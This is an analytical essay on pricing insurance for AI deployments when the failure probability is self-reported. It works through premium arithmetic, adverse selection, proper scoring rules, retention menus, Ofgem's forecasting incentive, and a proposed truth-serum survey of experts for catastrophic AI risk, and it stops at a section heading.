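# Insuring AI deployments when the premium depends on the developer's or the model's own estimate of failure

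## What it means for an AI developer or model to supply the probability behind a premium

An insurer agrees to cover an uncertain loss in exchange for a premium, a price agreed in advance. A company that uses an AI system, the deployer, may want cover in case the system pays out money it should not, deletes a customer's records or gives advice that leads to a lawsuit. The company that trained the model, the developer, may want cover too. Before selling it, the insurer has to decide whether to take the risk, on what terms and at what price. This is called underwriting, and for AI systems it depends on the probability that the system fails, which insurers have very little historical data to estimate.

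Insurers estimate the probability of a car crash or house fire from decades of claims. For AI systems, the people who built or run the model usually have the best information, and the model itself can also state how likely it is to get a task wrong. A self-report is a failure probability that comes from the insured side of the contract, whether from the developer, the deployer or the model. It is useful because the insured party knows more than the insurer does, but that party also pays a lower premium if it reports a low probability.

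### From a probability to a premium

Werner and Modlin, in *Basic Ratemaking*, a standard text for trainee actuaries, build their subject on one equation, which balances premium against losses, expenses and profit. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* applies that balance to a portfolio of many contracts, because fixed expenses and the cost of capital are hard to assign to any single one. For one customer, a simple version runs:

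premium = number of tasks × probability of failure × average cost of a failure × (1 + loading)

The first three terms multiply to the expected loss. The loading is what the insurer adds for expenses, capital and uncertainty.

Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 100,000 refunds a year and fails on 2 in every 1,000, for example by paying the wrong customer. If each failure costs $2,000, the expected loss from 200 failures is $400,000. With a 25% loading, the premium is $500,000.

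If the retailer instead reports 1 failure in 1,000, the expected loss on paper drops to $200,000 and the premium to $250,000. The agent hasn't changed, so the insurer still faces $400,000 of claims and loses $150,000 before paying for staff or capital. The insurer could have taken the number of refunds from a transaction log and the cost of a failure from past invoices, but it had no such record for the probability of failure when it signed.

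Chance affects the insurer's costs much less than an error in the reported failure probability does. If failures are independent, the yearly count typically differs from the expected 200 by about 14, which changes costs by about $28,000. A reported probability that is wrong by a factor of two changes them by $200,000.

Actual contracts add terms to the formula, usually including a retention, the part of each loss that the insured party bears. If the retailer bears the first $500 of every failure, the insurer expects to pay $300,000 and charges $375,000. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) price an AI agent's task similarly. They multiply the chance of a claim by the expected loss between a deductible and a limit, then reduce the result for the share that the customer retains and for doubt about whether the agent caused the harm. Their premium applies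 one loading to the expected loss and another to the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

Insurers add that second loading because failures are often not independent. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that many applications may run on one model and share its faults. Insurers call this correlated loss, and a portfolio of a thousand retailers offers little protection if they all use the same agent. Loadings can therefore run well above 25%. For example, *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of AI adoption, uses a baseline pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover expected loss, stress losses, expenses and capital costs. Where the loading scales with the expected loss, a higher loading also increases the reward for understating the probability of failure, because each dollar of expected loss that the insured party hides saves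 it more than a dollar of premium.

Economists divide the problems caused by private information into two kinds, which Finkelstein (2025), in *Asymmetric Information*, calls hidden types and hidden actions. Adverse selection is the hidden-type problem: worse risks tend to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. Suppose half of all retailers run agents that fail once in 1,000 refunds, and the other half run agents that fail three times in 1,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $500,000. The retailers with the more reliable agents have expected losses of only $200,000, so they decide the cover is too expensive and leave. The insurer is left with customers whose expected losses are $600,000 each and has to charge $750,000.

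Moral hazard, the hidden-action problem, is taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A retailer with full cover has less reason to pay staff to check large refunds before they go out. A retention restores some of that reason, but it does not correct the original premium. If the retailer dismisses its checkers in March, the failure rate it honestly reported in January is out of date.

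### Three kinds of self-report

An insurer may receive an estimate of the probability that one task fails, that a whole deployment fails, or that a disaster occurs. The main difference is whether anyone can tell from later events that the estimate was wrong.

A model can estimate its chance of failing one task, for instance a 1 in 500 chance that it has misread a particular refund request. The outcome is known quickly but is little evidence about the estimate, since a task with a 1 in 500 chance of failure can still fail. Over many thousands of tasks, an insurer can check whether those with a stated risk of 1% fail about 1% of the time (calibration) and whether the tasks that failed had been given higher risks than those that succeeded (discrimination). If 0.2% of the retailer's refunds fail, an agent that assigned a 0.2% risk to every refund would have perfect calibration but no discrimination.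 The insurer could set the annual premium from that figure but could not use it to pick out the refunds that need a second look.

The model pays no premium, so its motive for giving a low estimate of failure is less obvious than a company's. But the deployer chooses the model and writes its instructions, and if the model's stated confidence lowers the premium, the deployer has a reason to prefer a confident model.

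A developer or deployer can also state a failure rate for a deployment as a whole, like the retailer's 1 in 1,000. Outcomes are a good check on that rate if volumes are high and failures are noticed. The agent handles about 8,300 refunds in the first month, which would produce about 8 failures at the retailer's stated rate and about 17 at the true rate. If the stated rate were correct, the chance of seeing 17 or more failures would be less than 1 in 100. By the end of the year, there is no reasonable doubt that the stated rate is too low. The check is much weaker for a deployment with 500 tasks a year, or for one whose errors nobody notices. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) give an example of the second problem in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. If an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code that exploits it, the victim and the victim's insurer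 may never learn that AI was involved.

Experience, by contrast, cannot settle whether a developer's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is right. Weil and colleagues work through a case in which an AI agent does $50,000 of damage and also creates a 0.001% risk of a mass-casualty event that would cost $5 trillion. They propose that a court could add the expected cost of that event, $50 million, to the damages. A premium would use the same arithmetic and depend just as heavily on the probability estimate. If the risk were put at 0.0001%, the payment would fall to $5 million. If the chance of a disaster were 1 in 100,000 each year, it would take about 300,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than that.

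A developer that had caused losses on this scale would be unable to pay the damages it owed, and so would its insurer. A penalty for a false report would therefore have almost no force if it fell due only after the disaster. This kind of report seems to me the most different of the three, because its honesty can be neither tested nor enforced.

### Why an insurer would still ask

An insurer could refuse any estimate it had not produced itself, but it would then need another source of data. Insurers usually use past claims, and Xu and colleagues note that histories of closed claims for AI agents do not yet exist. They therefore tested their pricing method mainly on simulated customers and on records of coding agents at work. The public record of AI harms is also incomplete. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), it consists of voluntary reports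 and harms too visible to hide, and companies have strong reasons not to disclose the rest.

Even a good record goes out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for AI insurance with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, reports that the length of task an agent can finish without help doubles roughly every four months. Policies commonly run for a year. If the retailer in the example moves to a new model in July and the failure rate doubles to 4 in 1,000, claims for the year come to $600,000 against a premium of $500,000, even though the January figure was accurate and honestly reported. The insurer could not have predicted the increase from last year's claims, but might have from the developer's tests of the new model.

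The main reason to ask developers and deployers for a failure estimate is that they can see pre-release evaluations, logs of near misses and the details of their own safeguards. The safeguards matter a great deal. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The models were similar in ability and age, but the results varied dramatically, apparently because their safeguards differed. An insurer that knew only which generation of model a customer used would have charged the same premium for all of them.

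Insurers often know less than that. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes carriers that cannot see which models their clients use, for what purposes, or whether the clients' claimed controls exist. In response, many carriers are seeking the right to exclude AI losses from ordinary corporate policies. The specialist policies now on sale cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

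A developer that would never let an insurer read its test results might still agree to give a probability. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, observes that a developer can share what its private information implies about risk without sharing the security-sensitive information itself.

The insurer cannot simply correct for bias in the reported failure rates. If it doubles every reported rate because it assumes customers halve the true one, a customer that reported honestly pays twice what it should and will halve its own figure the next year.

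### Four positions

Proposals for handling this problem fall into four camps, though some people have a foot in more than one.

The first camp would write contracts under which an honest report is also the cheapest one. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, designs terms, including a schedule of penalties, under which a company gains nothing by naming a more reliable model than the one it deploys. Trout (2024) applies the idea to catastrophes, with a government fee based on a survey of experts that includes the developers who must pay it. The underlying theory is that of proper scoring rules, which pay forecasters based on their forecast and the outcome, and pay the most on average when forecasters state what they really believe. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (2026) lists insurance underwriting as one use of such payments, and the reporters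 in its main application are AI systems.

A second camp, mainly Xu and colleagues, would price each task from the agent's own record of actions. An insurer could also use the agent's stated confidence, but Xu and colleagues convert the record into expected losses by fixed rules, so their version does not depend on the model's own claims. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) also prices each task separately, using an estimate of failure that allows for false alarms and missed failures.

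Trout, Koyejo and colleagues hold the third position, that premiums should be based on what outsiders can check, such as audits, independent tests and measured use. Cristian Trout, the lead author, also wrote the 2024 survey proposal alone. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because the survey deals with disasters that private insurers cannot cover and the later blueprint deals mostly with everyday business use.

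The fourth position is that private insurers cannot price the largest AI risks, whoever estimates the probability of failure. Schwarcz and Wolff, its main proponents, expect insurers to fall back on crude measures such as a firm's size and industry, as they did with cyber insurance. In the refund example, the insurer would charge the retailer based on its revenue, so the retailer would get no discount for using an agent that failed half as often.

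Much of the disagreement is about facts. Pricing from an agent's stated confidence makes sense only if models can predict their own failures, including on the unusual tasks where large losses begin. Contracts that reward honesty need a payment big enough to outweigh the saving from a low report, which is $250,000 a year in the retailer's case, and they need an outcome to settle it. There is a good deal of experience from outside AI on whether such arrangements work when people have money at stake, because farmers, banks, drivers and companies buying cyber cover have all supplied the data behind their own price. All of the schemes for AI assume that developers will disclose what they know or that someone can make them. This includes the third, which relies on the access that a developer grants to its testers.

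## The case for contracts that reward an honest risk report

If an insurer will later see whether a failure happened, it can make an honest risk report the cheapest choice for its customer. It can do this with proper scoring rules, which statisticians developed for forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace these rules to work by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. They call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. An insurer needs a strictly proper rule because, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out, a rule that always pays nothing is proper but gives the forecaster no reason to be honest.

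### Scoring a forecast

A fine proportional to the gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) can reward a false report. A company that believes its risk is 2% expects an average gap of 0.0392 if it reports 2% and 0.02 if it reports zero, so lying roughly halves its expected fine. Gneiting and Raftery list a close relative of this formula, the linear score, as improper despite its intuitive appeal.

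Brier's rule squares the gap. If r is the report, p the true probability and y the outcome, the fine is (r − y)², and its expected value is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The company can't change the last term by reporting differently. The term before it is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting the truth costs the company least.

Good's logarithmic rule charges −ln r after a failure and −ln(1 − r) if there is none. The expected fine is also lowest at r = p, but the rule is much harsher when a failure occurs that the company reported as unlikely. Brier's rule never fines the company more than 1 after a failure, however sure it was that none would come, whereas the logarithmic fine has no upper limit and is infinite if the company reported zero.

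### Why a fine on top of an ordinary premium falls short

It is tempting to leave the usual policy alone and attach one of these fines to it. Take a deployer whose coding agent might destroy a client's database, a single loss of L = $10 million with a 2% chance of happening in the year. The policy covers the whole loss for a premium of rL. The deployer also pays a fine of k(r − y)², where k sets the scale. Its expected cost is

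rL + k(r − p)² + kp(1 − p)

which is lowest at

r = p − L/(2k)

The premium rises by $100,000 for every percentage point the deployer reports, while the expected fine barely changes when the report is close to the truth, so a small understatement always saves the deployer money on average. With k = $1 billion, the deployer does best by reporting 1.5%. With k = $100 million, the formula gives a negative number, so the deployer reports zero.

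A larger k shrinks the error, but the fines become absurdly large before the error becomes small. At k = $1 billion, a deployer that reports 1.5% and then suffers the loss owes a fine of about $970 million on a policy that pays out $10 million. Bringing the report up to 1.98% would require a k of $25 billion.

An insurer that knows L and k could add the missing half a percentage point back before setting the premium. The deployer would still do best to report 1.5%, because the premium would rise with the report at the same rate, and the insurer would charge for 2%. But this correction works only when reports are above zero. At k = $100 million, every deployer with a risk below 5% reports zero, so the insurer can't tell from the report how much to add back.

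### Setting the premium and the retained loss together

The better solution is to build the penalty into the cover itself. Each report r selects a premium a(r), which the company pays in any case, and a retained loss b(r), which it bears only if the failure happens. A company with true probability p that reports r expects to pay

a(r) + p × b(r)

Assume for now that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about this average. For any one report, the expected cost is a straight line in p, and the company chooses whichever line is lowest at its own p. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave: its slope never increases as p grows. Call this edge C(p). Honesty is optimal when the line for each report r touches the edge at p = r. The line is then a tangent, which fixes both parts of the policy:

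b(r) = C′(r)

a(r) = C(r) − r × C′(r)

The insurer can therefore start from any concave curve and use its tangents as the policies. A false report gives the company the tangent at some other point, and because a tangent to a concave curve never passes below the curve, the false report can't lower the company's expected cost. Savage proved the equivalent result for forecasts in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery use a convex curve because their forecaster maximises a reward instead of minimising a cost.

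The retailer with 100,000 refunds a year and a cost of $2,000 per failure shows how this works. Suppose the insurer makes the retailer bear all $2,000 of each failure if it reports a rate of zero, and lowers that share evenly until it reaches nothing at a reported rate of 4 in 1,000. With a fixed charge of $120,000 included in the premium, the formulas give these policies:

| Reported failures per 1,000 | Annual premium | Retailer bears, per failure | Expected cost if true rate is 1 | Expected cost if true rate is 2 | Expected cost if true rate is 3 |
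|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $145,000 | $1,500 | $295,000 | $445,000 | $595,000 |
| 2 | $220,000 | $1,000 | $320,000 | $420,000 | $520,000 |
| 3 | $345,000 | $500 | $395,000 | $445,000 | $495,000 |

The honest report has the lowest cost in each of the last three columns. A retailer with 2 failures in 1,000 saved $250,000 by reporting 1 under the ordinary policy, but the same lie costs it $25,000 under this contract. The retailer never pays more than the actual cost of a failure, and the insurer needs only a count of failures that both sides accept, not access to anyone's test results. This is the strongest form of the case for paying for honest reports, and I think it is a good one when failures are frequent and visible.

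If the insurer covered every failure in full, b would be zero for every report, C would be flat, and the premium would have to be the same for everyone. A company that bears none of the loss cares only about the premium, so if the premium varied with the report, the company would report whichever probability made it lowest. For the premium to vary while reports stay honest, the insured has to keep part of the loss, and it has to keep more of it the safer it claims to be.

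*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) already models an AI policy with partial cover, defined by a premium and a coverage level between 0 and 1, in a setting where the insurer cannot observe how much effort the AI company puts in. A menu designed to reward honest risk reports would offer several such pairs and let the company choose.

### Who pays for the honesty

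The most reliable customers pay more than their expected loss. In the table, the retailer with 1 failure in 1,000 pays $95,000 more than its expected loss of $200,000, while the retailer with 3 pays $105,000 less than its expected loss of $600,000. Other numbers would change the amounts but not the pattern. The insurer's expected profit on each customer is C(p) minus the expected loss, and if customers bear less than the whole loss, that profit has to fall as the risk rises. A reliable retailer that cared only about its average cost would cancel the policy.

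So the scheme needs customers who dislike risk enough to pay for protection, or who have to buy cover because a client or a law requires it. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, analysed the first kind. In their model, insurers that cannot tell good risks from bad ones offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. The risky customers choose full cover, because the cheaper policy would leave too much of the loss with them. The choice of policy therefore reveals a customer's probability of loss without anyone having to state it.

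Suppose some of the database deployers have a 1% chance of losing $10 million, the rest have a 3% chance, and each riskier deployer would pay up to about $500,000 for full cover against an expected loss of $300,000. Under a standard model of risk aversion (exponential utility, with the same aversion for both kinds), an insurer can sell a safer deployer only about $3.6 million of cover at its fair rate of 1%. If the insurer offered more at that rate, the riskier deployers would switch to the cheaper policy. A safer deployer has to leave the other $6.4 million uninsured to show that it is safe.

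Competition can make even this arrangement unstable. If fewer than about one deployer in eight is risky, a rival can offer everyone full cover at the average rate, and the safer deployers will prefer it even though they subsidise the rest. That offer doesn't last, because another insurer can attract the safer deployers with slightly less cover at a lower price. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that such a market may have no stable set of contracts.

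The insurer also has to know about all of the customer's cover. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later returned to the model and let customers buy extra insurance without disclosing it. With two types of customer, everyone then buys the same basic policy at a shared rate, and the riskier customers top it up to full cover at their own rate. An AI deployer could similarly claim to be very safe at no cost to itself if it insured its retention elsewhere, or if the developer privately promised to reimburse its retained losses.

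### A menu that ran for years

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used a menu like this in price controls between 2005 and 2021. The companies that own electricity and gas networks are monopolies, so Ofgem limits what they may recover from customers. To set the limit, Ofgem needs to know what the companies will have to spend, which they know best. Here the companies are tempted to overstate this figure, because a company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference.

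*British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 ruling by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains how the menu, called the Information Quality Incentive, worked for local electricity networks. Ofgem compared each company's spending forecast with its own estimate of efficient spending. A company that forecast 90% of Ofgem's estimate kept 65% of any saving, bore 65% of any overspend and received an upfront reward of £3.1 million for every £100 million of that estimate. A company that forecast 130% had only a 45% share of any saving or overspend and paid an upfront penalty of £3.9 million per £100 million. As in the refund table, a company that claimed low costs got better terms and took on a larger share of the outcome.

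On paper, the menu made an honest forecast the most profitable choice, as the theory predicted. Without the upfront payments, a company that expected to spend £100 million, exactly Ofgem's estimate, would have gained £3.4 million by forecasting £130 million. With them, its best choice was the honest forecast, which earned £1.7 million. But a forecast of £110 million still earned £1.5 million, so exaggerating by 10% cost the company only £200,000. Any smooth menu has this weakness, because the penalty for a false report grows with the square of the error and is therefore very small for small errors.

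Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides, gives a starker example from gas distribution. A company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million would have earned £12.1 million, only £0.3 million less than it could have earned. The slides also show that companies had forecast more than they later expected to spend, by as much as 23% in some groups. Ofgem accepted that some of the gap could be real savings the companies had found since forecasting, but it also suspected inflated forecasts and had no clear way to separate the two.

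Ofgem then weakened its menu. In the 2014 settlement for local electricity networks, all five company groups still under review had forecast costs 3.8% to 13.4% above Ofgem's estimate. Ofgem had tightened that estimate after the companies submitted their plans, and under the original terms none of them would have earned an upfront reward. It therefore moved the break-even point from 100% to 102.9% of its estimate, which cost consumers about £290 million. British Gas, which pays the networks' charges, appealed, arguing that companies would now expect Ofgem to soften penalties in future rounds too. Ofgem replied that companies would stop trying to forecast well if changes to its method could eliminate every reward. The CMA partly upheld the appeal, which cut the companies' revenue by around £105 million, according to *Electricity distribution*, a commentary by the economics consultancy Oxera.

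By March 2018 Ofgem had concluded that the incentive, in its existing form, was not working as intended. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) dropped it for gas networks and electricity transmission, mainly because the menu worked only if the regulator's estimate was independent of the companies' forecasts, and Ofgem could not be confident that it was for these networks. If the estimate is not independent, a company that inflates its forecast may also raise the benchmark Ofgem judges it against. Ofgem added that the scheme was complex and that people often misunderstood it.

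The replacement relies more on what Ofgem can verify. Each company keeps a fixed share of any underspend against its allowance and bears the same share of any overspend. That share is a weighted average of 50% for costs that Ofgem can estimate confidently from independent evidence and 15% for the rest, so a company whose costs are easier to check keeps more of what it saves. A separate incentive rewards or penalises the business plans themselves, by up to 2% of allowed spending. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) lists the first results, which ranged from a £64.1 million penalty for National Grid's electricity transmission company to a £21.8 million reward for a Scottish one. Some network companies asked for the old menu back, but Ofgem kept a revised version of the new scheme. Oxera (2025) reports that six of eight companies earned rewards in Ofgem's latest decisions.

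I don't think this history refutes the theory, because Ofgem's menu broke two of its conditions. The benchmark was not fully independent, and the terms changed after the reports came in. The refund menu avoids the first problem by comparing the report only with failures that happen, but an AI insurer that built its rates from developers' own test data would have the same problem again. The small rewards for honest reporting are harder to avoid. A retailer that reports half its true failure rate under the refund menu loses $25,000 on an expected cost of $420,000, and a manager who is optimistic about next year's model may not notice the loss.

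### Caution and the cost of finding out

The honest menu was derived for a company that cares only about its average cost. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) describe an analyst who gives a project a 75% chance of success and earns 100 × [1 − (r − y)²] for reporting r, where y is now 1 for success. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% earns 75 either way, which a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers.

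Under such rules, risk-averse people generally shift their reports towards even odds, according to earlier research reviewed by Liu and Saona, so they would overstate a 2% chance of failure. The refund menu also encourages overstatement, because reporting a higher rate brings more cover. Overstatement is less dangerous to an insurer than understatement, but it still makes customers hard to compare, because a risk-averse company with a reliable agent can send the same report as a more risk-tolerant company whose agent fails more often.

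If the insurer knows how much the company dislikes risk, it can adjust the payments so that honesty is optimal again. Liu and Saona derive this adjustment for exponential utility, but the insurer usually won't know how risk-averse the company is. They also identify the rules that work for every degree of risk aversion. Except when the company reports complete certainty, these rules can reward it only for naming the likelier outcome, which is useless when everyone already agrees that failure is less likely than not. Another method in the literature pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. The company's score would set its probability of receiving, say, a $50,000 rebate, and its attitude to risk would no longer distort the report. I have not seen an insurer try this method.

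The basic theory best fits large, diversified companies because they come closest to caring only about average outcomes, but they also need insurance the least.

Even when a contract makes honest reporting optimal, the estimate may be poor because the company may not know its own risk. If a proper evaluation of the agent costs $200,000 and a better-informed report would save the company $25,000, the company will skip the evaluation and report an honest guess. Liu and Saona ask which payment rule gives the strongest incentive to do the research when payments have fixed limits. For a yes-or-no outcome, the best rule needs only two payment schedules, one for reports above the estimate both sides started with and one for reports below it. An insurer that mainly wants its customers to run tests might therefore do better with two policies than with a menu of many, though it would learn less about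 how risky each customer is.

### Failures too rare to score

Scoring does the least to discourage underreporting when failures are rare and very expensive. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance (p) of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion, so the expected loss is $1 million. With a quadratic fine and k = $1 billion, a company that reports zero risk raises its expected fine by k × p², or $10, and saves $1 million in premium.

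The logarithmic rule does better. With the same k, a company that estimates its risk at 1 in 10,000 but reports 1 in 100,000 raises its expected fine by about $140,000. But it saves $900,000 in premium, so it still profits from underreporting.

One reply is to raise the stakes. Under the logarithmic rule, if k were $90 billion, the company's best report would be about 90% of the true risk, but the fine would be over $800 billion if the disaster happened. The quadratic rule would need a k of $500 trillion to bring the report as close to the true risk.

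Changing how the fine is designed doesn't solve this problem. Reporting zero can hurt a company only if the failure happens, since otherwise its fine is no higher than an honest company's. If the failure has probability p and causes a loss of L, and the company can pay at most W, lying adds at most p × W to its expected fine and saves p × L in premium. Lying is therefore cheaper whenever the company can't cover the full loss. For example, if a company with $1 billion faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion loss, lying saves it $1 million in premium and adds at most $100,000 to its expected fine.

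A menu that sets the premium and retention together avoids this contest, but it is subject to the same limit on what the company can pay. Suppose the menu covers risks from zero to 2 in 10,000, and the retained loss falls evenly across that range from $10 billion to nothing. A company with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 would retain $5 billion if it reported honestly and $10 billion if it reported zero. If it has only $1 billion, either loss would bankrupt it, so it will take whichever policy has the lower premium.

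The insurer can shrink the menu so that no retention exceeds $1 billion. Honesty is then optimal again, but the company keeps so little of the loss that the policy is close to full cover. As a result, the premium can rise by only $25,000 between a report of zero and a report of 1 in 10,000, while the expected loss rises by $1 million. Making the company deposit the $1 billion in advance would guarantee that it could pay, but would not raise the limit on retentions. If the money cost the company 5% a year, the deposit would cost $50 million a year, or fifty times the expected loss.

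Scoring more frequent events is a better reply. Suppose a disaster can happen only after a safeguard fails, and the safeguard has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year. With a quadratic fine and k = $1 billion, a company that reports zero for the safeguard raises its expected fine by $100,000 instead of $10. If safeguards fail many times a year across a large deployment, the insurer could use ordinary retentions, as in the refund menu.

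But fining a company for near misses gives it a reason not to record them, and the company usually keeps the log. The insurer also needs to know how often a failed safeguard leads to a disaster. In this example the rate is 1 in 100, but checking that figure would take centuries of near misses, and the contract cannot reward a company for stating it honestly. Trout's survey would pay for such numbers through Bayesian truth serum, which scores answers against other people's answers, though the developers taking part would still have a reason to underreport.

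## The case for surveying experts and developers about disasters that no outcome can score

Trout proposes the survey as part of a national scheme for AI disasters. The government would indemnify AI developers by paying the damages they owed after a disaster too large for any insurer. In return, it would charge them fees based on the survey's estimate of the probability of such a disaster.

### A fee for each training run

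Any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of effective compute would have to join. Effective compute is the number of calculations in the training run, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. The developer would pay a fee for each run based on the run's effective compute.

The fee depends on two estimates. A government agency, perhaps the Department of Homeland Security, would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. Independent experts and the developers themselves would estimate the probabilities in a survey held about once a year. A typical question would be how likely a given disaster is within a given period for a model of a given size. The fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey, and a developer that skipped the most recent survey could not train a new frontier model.

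The last section described a company with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss. If the survey gives the same probability, the company's fee is $1 million. The company pays it whether or not anything goes wrong, so the fee affects even a company that could never pay $10 billion. After human extinction, the government could not pay either, so the fee would be only a tax on risk.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation for AI harms may leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits. Trout answers that a government can't credibly refuse to help victims or to rescue a vital industry, so it already carries this risk and charges nothing for it. That answer is good if the fee is about right, but a fee that is much too low turns the scheme into a subsidy. Trout's later *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that badly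 designed programmes of this kind create severe moral hazard.

The United States has indemnified nuclear power operators for fees proportional to each plant's maximum output. Trout objects that such a fee gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen the size of the plant. A fee based on effective compute has much the same flaw. Two developers whose models use the same effective compute pay the same fee, even if one has spent heavily on safeguards. The careful developer's fee falls only if the experts lower their estimate for all models at that level of compute, which lowers its rivals' fees just as much. The survey could ask about each developer separately, but then developers would be rating their competitors.

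Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, a method that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019. Developers give money to the projects they like, and the government tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets no top-up. The formula favours research that several developers want, which suits safety research because any of them can use the results. But a developer with $4 million could fraudulently obtain the $12 million top-up by giving $1 million itself and passing the rest through three partners in equal shares. Trout says the scheme would need defences against this.

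### How the truth serum scores an answer

The survey would pay respondents using the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each respondent picks an answer from a list and predicts what share of respondents will pick each answer. Each respondent's score has one part for the answer and one for the prediction.

The first part, the information score, is

ln(share who chose the answer ÷ average predicted share)

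where the average is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose a question asks whether the chance of some disaster is above 1%. On average, respondents predict that 25% will choose "above 1%", and 40% do. Everyone who chose it scores ln(1.6) = 0.47. The other answer drew 60% when respondents had predicted 75%, so it scores ln(0.8) = −0.22. The minority view earns more because it was more common than people expected.

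For the second part, the organisers take each answer in turn, multiply its actual share by ln(predicted share ÷ actual share), and add up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less. A respondent who predicted 25% for "above 1%" loses 0.05 points, and one who predicted 10% loses 0.31. This is the logarithmic rule from the last section, applied to the survey's own results, which are always available. If the two parts have equal weight, all the scores add up to zero.

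The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honest answers because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites a 1977 experiment in which students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign guessed that more of their fellow students would do it than those who refused did.

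To see how this creates an incentive to answer honestly, suppose all the experts initially think it equally likely that 60% or 20% of them will privately judge the risk to be above 1%. An expert who judges the risk to be above 1% takes that as evidence for the 60% case and predicts that 50% of the experts will answer "above 1%". An expert who judges it to be lower predicts 33%. The worried expert knows that these lower predictions will pull the average prediction below 50%, and so expects "above 1%" to be a more common answer than the average prediction implies. On average, this expert gains 0.11 points by answering honestly and loses 0.19 by answering falsely.

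The argument assumes that the other respondents are honest. If everyone swapped the two answers, so that worried experts said "1% or below" and the rest said "above 1%", they would get the same scores as if they had all been honest. An expert who expected this would do best by lying too. The argument also assumes that respondents care only about their scores, but a developer also cares about its fee.

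### When the respondent also pays the fee

Trout's first remedy is to raise the payments until they exceed what a company saves by giving a low answer. This is much cheaper than the fines in the last section, because the truth serum pays out as soon as the survey closes. Suppose the agency averages the answers of 100 respondents. The company then cuts its $1 million fee by only $10,000 if it reports zero instead of 1 in 10,000. If an honest answer earns 0.3 points more than a lie, as it did for the worried expert, a payment of about $33,000 per point is enough.

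The required payment rises quickly if a respondent's opinion barely helps predict other people's. Suppose the two possible shares of worried experts were 60% and 50%, instead of 60% and 20%. The advantage of honesty would drop from 0.3 points to 0.02, and the payment would have to rise to about $500,000 per point. Nobody knows which case is closer for AI disasters, so the agency could not be sure it was paying enough.

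The second remedy is to ignore a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Trout says this might remove the conflict entirely, but notes that each developer could then profit by raising its competitors' fees. Overstating the risk can distort a fee more than understating it. Suppose the agency averages the answers, and the other 99 respondents all say 1 in 10,000. A developer that reports zero lowers a rival's fee by about $10,000, while one that reports 1% doubles the fee by adding $1 million. Using the median instead would largely prevent this, because one extreme answer hardly moves a median. Trout does not specify how to combine the answers. A developer would still lose points for a false answer, but it might accept the loss to slow a competitor down.

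Filling most of the panel with independent experts, the third remedy, limits what developers can achieve by lying and gives everyone more reason to expect honesty. But it also dilutes the private information that made developers worth asking. Suppose everyone on the panel expects 10% of respondents to choose "above 1%". One developer then sees an alarming internal test and changes its mind. It knows that nobody else has seen the test, so it still expects a share of about 10% and expects either answer to score about zero. The truth serum therefore gives it almost no reward for revealing what it knows. If all five developers on the panel had seen similar results, and each knew that the others had, about 15% of respondents would choose "above 1%", and that answer would score nearly 0.4. The method is therefore better at collecting worries that several developers share than at revealing information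 that only one has.

Trout would also fine developers heavily for colluding and pay modest rewards to whistleblowers. If five developers agreed to report zero, they would cut the average by only 5%, so on a panel like this the independent majority protects the fee more than the fines do. Fines are also hard to apply when developers understate the risk without colluding. They all know that low answers reduce their fees, and an investigator has no correct answer to compare theirs with.

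A developer could lower its fee more effectively by influencing the other 95 respondents. Independent experts learn much of what they know about frontier models from developers, who can publish reassuring test results and hold back worrying ones. Trout would stop participants from running their own surveys of experts shortly before the official one, but that rule would not cover selective publication.

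### Tests with small stakes

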